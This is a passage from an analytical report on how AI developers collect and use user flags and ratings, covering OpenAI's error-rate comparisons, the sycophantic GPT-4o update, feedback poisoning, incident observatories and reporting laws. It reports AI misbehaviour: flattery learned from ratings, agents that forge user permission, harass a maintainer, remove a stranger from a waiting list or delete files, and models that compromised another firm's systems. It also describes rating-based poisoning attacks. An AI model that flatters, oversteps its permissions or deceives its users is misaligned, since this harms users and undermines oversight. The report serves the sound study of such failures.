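| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 33% less likely to be false | 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 23% more likely to be correct | 3% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | No figure in the announcement |

The first row comes from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 and the last from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). The August release of GPT-5.6 brought larger gains. On flagged conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's was roughly 30% lower.

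OpenAI described GPT-5.5's claims as 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. This is impossible if the predecessor was already correct more than about 81% of the time, so OpenAI may have meant that the claims were 23% less likely to be false.

OpenAI gives a simpler explanation for the small gain for whole responses, which is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Suppose the old model makes ten claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being false. About 65% of its responses will contain an error. If the new model's claims are 23% less likely to be false but it makes 12 per response, about 62% of its responses will contain an error, a relative improvement of only 5%.

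OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a more direct measure by checking whether the model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the flagged error and made substantially fewer errors overall. This measure is closer to a true regression test, because a model could correct a flagged dose and still get a date wrong in the same response.

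### Why a new model can look better than it is

Tests built from an old model's errors are biased against that model. Suppose a model errs on 50% of all prompts, but unevenly. On half of the prompts, the hard ones, it errs 90% of the time, and on the other half it errs 10% of the time. The developer runs each prompt once and keeps those that produced an error. Of these, 90% will be hard prompts. If the developer runs the same model on them again, its error rate will be:

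0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

Now suppose a new model also errs on 50% of all prompts, but its errors are unrelated to the old model's. It will err on 50% of the selected prompts, compared with 82% for the old model. This makes it look 39% better ((82 − 50) / 82), although the two are equally good overall.

Even an unchanged model would seem to improve if the developer compared the rerun with the original responses, all of which contained an error. Its error rate would fall from 100% to 82% by chance alone.

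If the old model is rerun on prompts selected because it erred on them, its expected error rate equals its average error rate across all prompts plus the variance in its error rate across prompts divided by that average. The bias disappears if every prompt is equally hard, but it can be very large when errors are rare and concentrated. For example, a model that errs 90% of the time on 1% of prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest has an average error rate of about 1%, but it would err about 81% of the time when rerun on the selected prompts. A new model with the same average error rate and unrelated failures would err on only about 1% of those prompts, so it would appear to make 99% fewer errors even though it is no better overall.

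Successive models from one company usually share many failures, which makes the bias smaller. In the first example, suppose 80% of the prompts that were hard for the old model, and 20% of those that were easy, are hard for the new one. The new model still errs on 50% of all prompts, but on 69% of the selected ones, so it looks 16% better. That is close to the 18% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4's responses. The example's numbers are invented, so it shows only that a bias of plausible size could produce an illusory gain like this, not that GPT-5.4's gain was an illusion.

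OpenAI's published method doesn't rule this out, because it describes the flagged conversations as coming from users of "prior models" without naming the models. If those users were talking to GPT-5.2, the comparison with GPT-5.4 is biased against GPT-5.2. If they were talking to a much older model, the bias may be small, although GPT-5.2 could still share more of that model's failures than GPT-5.4 does. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use, but it doesn't warn about using them to compare models. It does recognise the problem in the Astra card, which says that older models' lower scores on a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

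OpenAI also tests its models on prompts typical of fact-heavy conversations and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which offers a partial check on whether selection explains the gains on flagged conversations. If selection explained most of the gains, they should be largest on the flagged conversations. But GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on the medical, legal and financial prompts, compared with 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about 60% on all three sets. Most of the recent progress is therefore probably real. The check isn't conclusive, because OpenAI says it selected all three sets to show where "the model" is most likely to make things up and doesn't specify which model. The announcement of GPT-5.4 gave no such comparison.

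Outsiders can't settle the matter because they don't have access to the conversations. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

A fairer test would collect the same number of flagged conversations from each model and run both models on all of them. In the first example, each model would err on 82% of its own flagged prompts and 50% of the other's, so both would have an overall error rate of 66%. The developer would have to wait until users had flagged enough of the new model's responses, so the test couldn't confirm an improvement until some weeks after release.

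### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the tests above, flags only help to measure a model. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train one, which produced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o mentioned earlier. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a new signal based on users' ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward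 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Including predicted user ratings in the reward can train a model to flatter. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest response scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two tie when ratings make up a third of the reward, and above that share training favours flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its actual reward weights.

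Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

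The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to improve those same ratings. Testing on more users would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured their liking for flattery more precisely.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model's flattery. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) describes one in which the user proposed selling ice over the internet by sending customers water to refreeze. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

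By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* later reported significant advances in reducing sycophancy.

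It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives warning signs enough weight. In August 2026, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in simulated conversations about self-harm complied with policy, significantly lower than the previous default model's 96.7%. OpenAI released the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate why the results differed. These trials were better evidence than the 2025 ratings because they looked for unsafe responses, but OpenAI had again trusted favourable results from users over a worrying result from its own tests.

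### Finding problems and training on ratings

When a developer uses flags to find problems, a person reviews each flag and can reject it. If a doctor flags a business plan for a tobacco company, the reviewer sees that the response followed the rules, and the model stays the same. When ratings serve as rewards, nobody reviews them first, so training makes the model more likely to produce whatever people rate highly, whether their reasons are good or bad.

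The same bias in users' reactions therefore does much more damage in training. If people seldom object to flattery, a developer that uses flags only to find problems will miss some of it, but one that trains on users' ratings will create more. Ratings may then improve, and a developer that judges success by them will not see the problem.

Ratings can still be useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could have people investigate any topic where thumbs-downs suddenly increase. Removing ratings from training wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, since people who compare responses for a developer can also prefer the flattering one.

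### How noisy user feedback is

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from users' complaints. Most of the evidence concerns comments in the chat itself, such as "that's not what I asked", which resemble the text of a flag. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative comments followed unsatisfactory answers, which suggests that they contain useful information. But when a strong model used the comments to improve a weaker model's answers, the results were not necessarily better than when it answered from scratch. Training on such feedback raised scores on MTBench, a common test of chat models, but not on a harder test.

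Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies mainly in how researchers judge the improved answers. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error into answers to 500 difficult prompts, making 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts instead deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to correct the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment.

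Both models corrected more errors when they saw a user's comment. Gemini corrected 95.6% of the inserted errors with a comment and 86.3% without one, while Qwen corrected 77.9% and 42.7%. On 1,000 real conversations, the figures were 89% and 70% for Gemini, and 53% and 26% for Qwen. The results for real conversations are weaker evidence because the judge model counted an answer as corrected if it addressed the user's comment, which favours models that have seen the comment. Its judgements also agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

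Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger judge model compare two corrected answers, one written with the comment and one without, and choose the better one without seeing the comment. When a model had fixed an inserted error only with the comment's help, the judge should always have preferred the answer written with it. It did so for 80.9% of Qwen's answers but only 54.6% of Gemini's. A judge asked "Which answer is better?" may reward polish and miss the correction, so a developer testing a fix should instead ask whether the flagged error is gone, as OpenAI does with Astra.

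The study also shows why a developer shouldn't train on raw comments, even from honest users. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan. The complaint is useful for that person, but a model trained on it might give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which comments should apply to every user who asked the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

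### Hostile users

Some users may send misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a person who can only write prompts and rate the responses can change how a model behaves for everyone if the developer trains on those ratings. A few hundred ratings had a measurable effect, even when the researchers mixed in honest ratings, and the effect appeared in several subject areas. An attacker could use this method to make a model state false facts.

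The study found that such an attack can work, even though a user can only approve or disapprove of what the model already writes. What the model learned from contrived prompts carried over to ordinary ones. A determined group could easily submit a few hundred ratings, but a product with as many users as ChatGPT also collects far more honest ratings, so attackers might need many more to have the same effect there.

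When a campaign inflates a cluster's count with false flags, reviewers can dismiss them. But if false ratings go straight into training, the developer may not discover their effect until users notice it in the finished model.

### Training on checked flags

A developer can avoid much of this by using flags to choose which conversations need correcting and having someone qualified decide what the model should learn from them. If a parent flags an answer about a child's dose, a pharmacist would confirm the error and write the correct answer, and the developer would train on that answer instead of the parent's disapproval. An attacker's rating would then have no direct effect on the model, and one user's request for a vegan recipe would not become a rule for everyone.

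The main demand is on experts' time. In the screening example, reviewers received flags about 1,800 real violations a week. If an expert took 15 minutes to correct each one, the work would take 450 hours a week, nearly as much as the 560 hours that reviewers already spend reading flags. Most of those flags would concern faults the developer already knows about, so the developer could instead have experts correct ten varied examples from each cluster. With 60 clusters, that would take 150 hours.

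A cheaper option is to have a model filter the flags and experts check a sample of its decisions. That would remove many personal preferences and obvious mistakes, but a clever attacker would write flags that pass the filter. Experts can be fooled too, particularly outside their own field, and they may favour flattering responses, as users do, unless the developer tells them to watch for flattery. Checked flags still come only from users who noticed something wrong, so a model trained on them alone might keep making the errors users miss, even as it gets steadily better at avoiding the ones they catch.

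## Reports made outside the developer, and duties to receive and disclose them

Many people who could show that a model broke a rule never tell its developer. They instead post a screenshot on X, fill in an incident database's form or complain to a regulator. These reports can draw attention to a fault that the developer would have dismissed in its own screening. But they often lack the full conversation, the model version and the settings that a reviewer needs.

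### Why people report elsewhere

Some people who report a response elsewhere have already reported it to the developer. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI three times without getting an answer to what he had reported, and CCDH received one reply to 20 reports. Public complaints can get a faster response. They led OpenAI to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) mentions a failure of Replit's coding agent that users first reported on X and that forced the company to update the agent. But developers probably never see most posts about a bad response.

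Some people may not trust a company with evidence against its own product, especially if they have to identify themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and OpenAI's form for reporting content was not one of them. People also post in public to ask whether anyone else has seen the same behaviour, which a developer's form doesn't let them do.

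Sometimes the person harmed isn't a user. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym member whose AI agent, without its user's knowledge, removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to secure a place. The person removed had no conversation to flag and probably couldn't tell which model was responsible. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib, was in a similar situation. After he rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, which he reported on his own blog.

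A company that releases a downloadable AI model doesn't see the conversations people have with it on their own computers, and can't put a thumbs-down button under them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this finding as one reason for independent reporting.

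One fault can affect several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) points to jailbreaks that transfer between providers. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who finds such a jailbreak may need to warn a dozen organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more.

### FLARE-AI

That announcement, on 1 July 2026, introduced FLARE-AI, a single open-source form for reporting a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and the AI model host Hugging Face led the work and consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

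The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The parent who noticed the wrong painkiller dose in time would answer no to all three, and the form would then skip the questions about attackers. If the child had taken the medicine, the first answer would be yes and the report would count as an incident.

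If someone answers yes to the third question, the normal process stops and the form directs them to the appropriate authorities. The form doesn't accept the material, because possessing or sending such evidence can itself be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

Everyone else must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. When a reporter selects a product, the form shows links to the policies the response may have broken, so the parent wouldn't need to know that OpenAI has a Model Spec. The software then produces a standardised report that other software can read, and suggests recipients based on the product and the type of flaw. These can include developers, incident databases and security bodies such as CERT, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or downloads it and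 sends it themselves.

Most of that last step didn't work at launch. Zhu and colleagues called FLARE-AI a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Longpre and colleagues report that several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. But neither account describes a developer promising to investigate these reports, answer them or fix anything.

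In the trials, security researchers used prototypes of the FLARE-AI form to report flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, or whether someone without technical knowledge can use it well.

Easy distribution also increases the staff time spent on unfounded reports. If one goes to 12 organisations and each spends five minutes on it, it takes up an hour in total. The developers of curl struggled with bad reports even though those were sent only to them.

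By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. This protects reporters and avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal, but it also means FLARE-AI can't detect that 40 parents have reported the same wrong dose. The organisations that receive the reports have to count them, and if parents choose different recipients, each may receive too few to prompt an investigation.

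### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory instead looks for reports that people have already made in public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. In several of these incidents, an AI agent had invented a message from its user to give itself permission to act.

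Shaffer Shane and colleagues used software to search X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI along with either suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9 on how strongly it suggested "scheming" (an AI system covertly pursuing goals its user or developer doesn't share) or related behaviour, such as ignoring an order to stop. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

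Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. If the model had been one point stricter, the total would have been 182. The researchers tested the model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.77 compared with 0.70). This supports the scoring in general, but with so many cases at the cut-off, the count could still change a lot if the observatory switched to a different model.

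July's jump also looks less dramatic beside earlier months. Incidents rose from an average of about five a day in June to about ten in July, but the observatory had already recorded a peak of 10.5 a day in March. Much of July's rise was therefore a return towards the March level after a quiet June. The 30 days to 7 August did set a record, at 11.3 a day.

A rise in posts does not show that models are behaving worse, because use and attention also affect the count, just as they affect the number of flags. If the use of AI agents, their rate of misbehaviour and the share of cases that users post each rose by 25%, the count would rise by 95%, about as much as it did in July.

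Shaffer Shane and colleagues provide decent evidence against the simplest version of the attention explanation, that people were just talking more about AI. Between the first and last months of their study, incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. If more talk about AI explained the increase, all three should have grown at similar rates. As the researchers acknowledge, users may also have learned to post better evidence. Nor do the figures show whether agents behaved worse or were used more, and several popular agents came out during those months. Telling these apart would require the number of tasks agents carried out, which only the companies that run them have.

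The observatory's reports also cover a narrow part of AI use. Most of this year's reports came from software developers, who notice when an agent deletes their files and know how to describe it. Many other people can't share transcripts because of confidentiality. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. But screenshots can be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions.

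The scoring guide gives ordinary mistakes a 1, so a response that gives the wrong dose for a child would never count. A developer can use the observatory's posts to find agents that disobey their users, but the posts can't replace reading flags.

### Incident databases

The news-based AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 from May to July 2026. The observatory counted more than twice as many in July alone, though the two collections define incidents differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their cases, which were often technical and rarely produced human stories that attract journalists.

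Reporting can also be slow. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found that reports came an average of 170 days after the event. A developer that waited this long to learn about a dangerous fault might already have replaced the model.

Some projects use AI to sort the reports. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models classify the database's incidents in five ways. It also describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. The OECD runs a monitor that generates summaries and labels from news articles.

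OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, the monitor's entry on the observatory's July figures, treats more than 300 separate incidents as one. Its AI-generated explanation lists injury to people among the harms and calls the harms "direct and significant", whereas the observatory stressed that most of its cases had caused no significant harm. Someone who relied on the entry would count a single event and think it was much worse than most of the underlying cases.

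### Legal duties and app-store rules

A person who reports a bad response usually has no legal right to an answer. The main exceptions and near-exceptions differ in who can complain and what they can complain about.

| Rule | Who can report what | Who receives it | Must the reporter learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Anyone, about illegal content that a service hosts | The company | Yes |
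| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | A market surveillance authority | The Act doesn't guarantee it |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI, Article 15 | The public, about a generative AI service | The company | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The public, about a "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Google Play's AI policy | An app's users, about offensive content | The app's developer | No |

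Under the Digital Services Act, a company must confirm that it has received a notice, tell the sender what it decided and explain how to challenge the decision. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also offer a free appeal for at least six months and can't leave appeals entirely to software. If someone frequently sends clearly unfounded notices, Article 23 requires platforms to suspend handling of that person's notices after a warning. Anthropic's policy on unfounded notices closely resembles this rule.

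These duties may not cover an ordinary chatbot response. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provided. A conversation that someone publishes through a shared link fits this definition fairly well, and so does a customised GPT offered to the public. A private response fits badly because the model wrote it. Even if a court read the definition more broadly, Article 16 covers only illegal content. A response that gives the wrong painkiller dose is dangerous but usually not illegal, and an unwanted lecture about tobacco is not illegal either.

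Article 85 of the AI Act allows anyone to complain, and authorities must take complaints into account when they monitor the market, but the complaint has to concern a breach of the Act. A user could complain about a company whose chatbot hides the fact that it is an AI, because the Act requires disclosure, but not about a response that breaks only OpenAI's Model Spec.

This right is separate from the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, though people sometimes confuse the two. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, such as employees and contractors, who suspect that the provider is breaking the Act. An engineer who knows that a company is hiding safety tests could use it, but it isn't meant for the parent with the painkiller, who has no such connection.

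China has the clearest duty. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there must provide a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the result. When a company discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and inform the authorities. This covers much of what is missing in Europe. However, the same rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so even a well-designed complaints system can also help the state censor political speech.

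California's law has a much higher threshold. The critical safety incidents it covers include deaths or injuries from loss of control of a frontier model, so few user flags would qualify.

Google's rule on in-app reporting applies to everyday products, including Android apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. It also says developers should use the reports to improve their filters. Google can remove an app that doesn't comply, which gives small developers a strong incentive to add a report button. But the rule doesn't mention wrong answers or require anyone to reply to reports, and a developer could meet its reporting requirement without fixing the model.

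### What developers publish about flags

No major developer appears to publish how many flags it receives, how many its reviewers confirm and how many lead to a change. OpenAI comes closest with its tests on flagged conversations, but these compare the error rates of models and do not show how it handled the flags. Companies do publish figures on banned accounts and on child abuse material reported to the authorities, but these mostly cover violations by users rather than by the model.

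The Digital Services Act requires larger hosting companies to publish how many notices they receive of each type, what action they take, how many notices they process automatically and their median time to act. A developer could release the same figures for flags without exposing anyone's conversation.

These numbers would need context. In the earlier screening example, reviewers saw 1,800 real violations among 100,000 flags, but would see only 1,400 with the stricter screen. A company that published only confirmed violations could therefore report 22% fewer violations just by screening out more flags. It should also publish the results of its audits of dismissed flags and the number of conversations.

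Voluntary disclosure has been incomplete for more serious events. In summer 2026 OpenAI's security researchers ran a test without adequate safeguards, and their models compromised another AI company's systems. According to Matias and Zhang, developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The observatory's researchers want the law to require companies to monitor for and report serious loss-of-control incidents.

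### Publishing how well models follow their rules

Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes more broadly that developers publish a rule document and report regularly on whether their models follow it. In the report accompanying a new model, developers would give a test result for every behaviour in the document or explain why there isn't one. After release, they would keep publishing results from real use, perhaps on a live dashboard.

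Developers would also describe each significant violation, including how serious it was, how they investigated and resolved it, and what they changed to prevent another. Chan suggests linking these descriptions to the relevant rules. A parent who looked up OpenAI's rule on accurate information could then see whether wrong doses were an isolated error or part of a pattern. The doctor who objected to the tobacco plan could see that the model was following a rule, and object to the rule instead.

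The second part of the proposal concerns how developers enforce their rules internally, including whether a named employee is responsible and whether staff can report serious violations. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. The risk framework xAI published the next month described no measures to prevent such changes. Test results alone wouldn't have revealed this weakness before the incident.

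Existing rules require only part of this. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to send their rule documents to the AI Office. Signatories may also have to document how well their models follow rules related to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation, and report serious incidents. This duty probably doesn't cover rules unrelated to those risks, and the information goes to the AI Office, not the public.

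Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle to disclosure. The most informative details may concern how a company creates its training data, and competitors would like to copy those methods. A list of what the company monitors could also help attackers avoid detection. Chan accepts that public versions would need more redactions than those given to, for example, a government customer. These redactions would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the company had followed its own process or reported its results honestly.

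Readers may also struggle to interpret the figures. A model that follows a rule 98% of the time isn't necessarily better than another company's model that follows it 95% of the time, because the other company may have used harder tests or a stricter judge. In the stress tests of OpenAI's Model Spec, the choice of judge alone made a large difference. A low score can also mean that a behaviour is hard to teach, not that the company made little effort. Comparisons between a company's own models would be more reliable if it kept the tests and the judge the same.

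The most worrying objection is that publishing results could make the rules worse. A company that has to report how often its model breaks the rule "check the patient's age before giving a dose" could delete the rule or replace it with "take care with medical questions", which is much harder to break. Chan points out that a company might still work on the behaviour privately and publish the rule once its model could follow it. That would be better than abandoning the goal, but in the meantime users would have no published standard to cite when they flagged a wrong dose.

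Publishing earlier versions of the rules would make such changes easier to spot. Developers could also report how often independent reviewers disagree about each rule. If a developer replaced a precise rule with a vague one, its violation rate might fall, but the reviewers would probably disagree more often.
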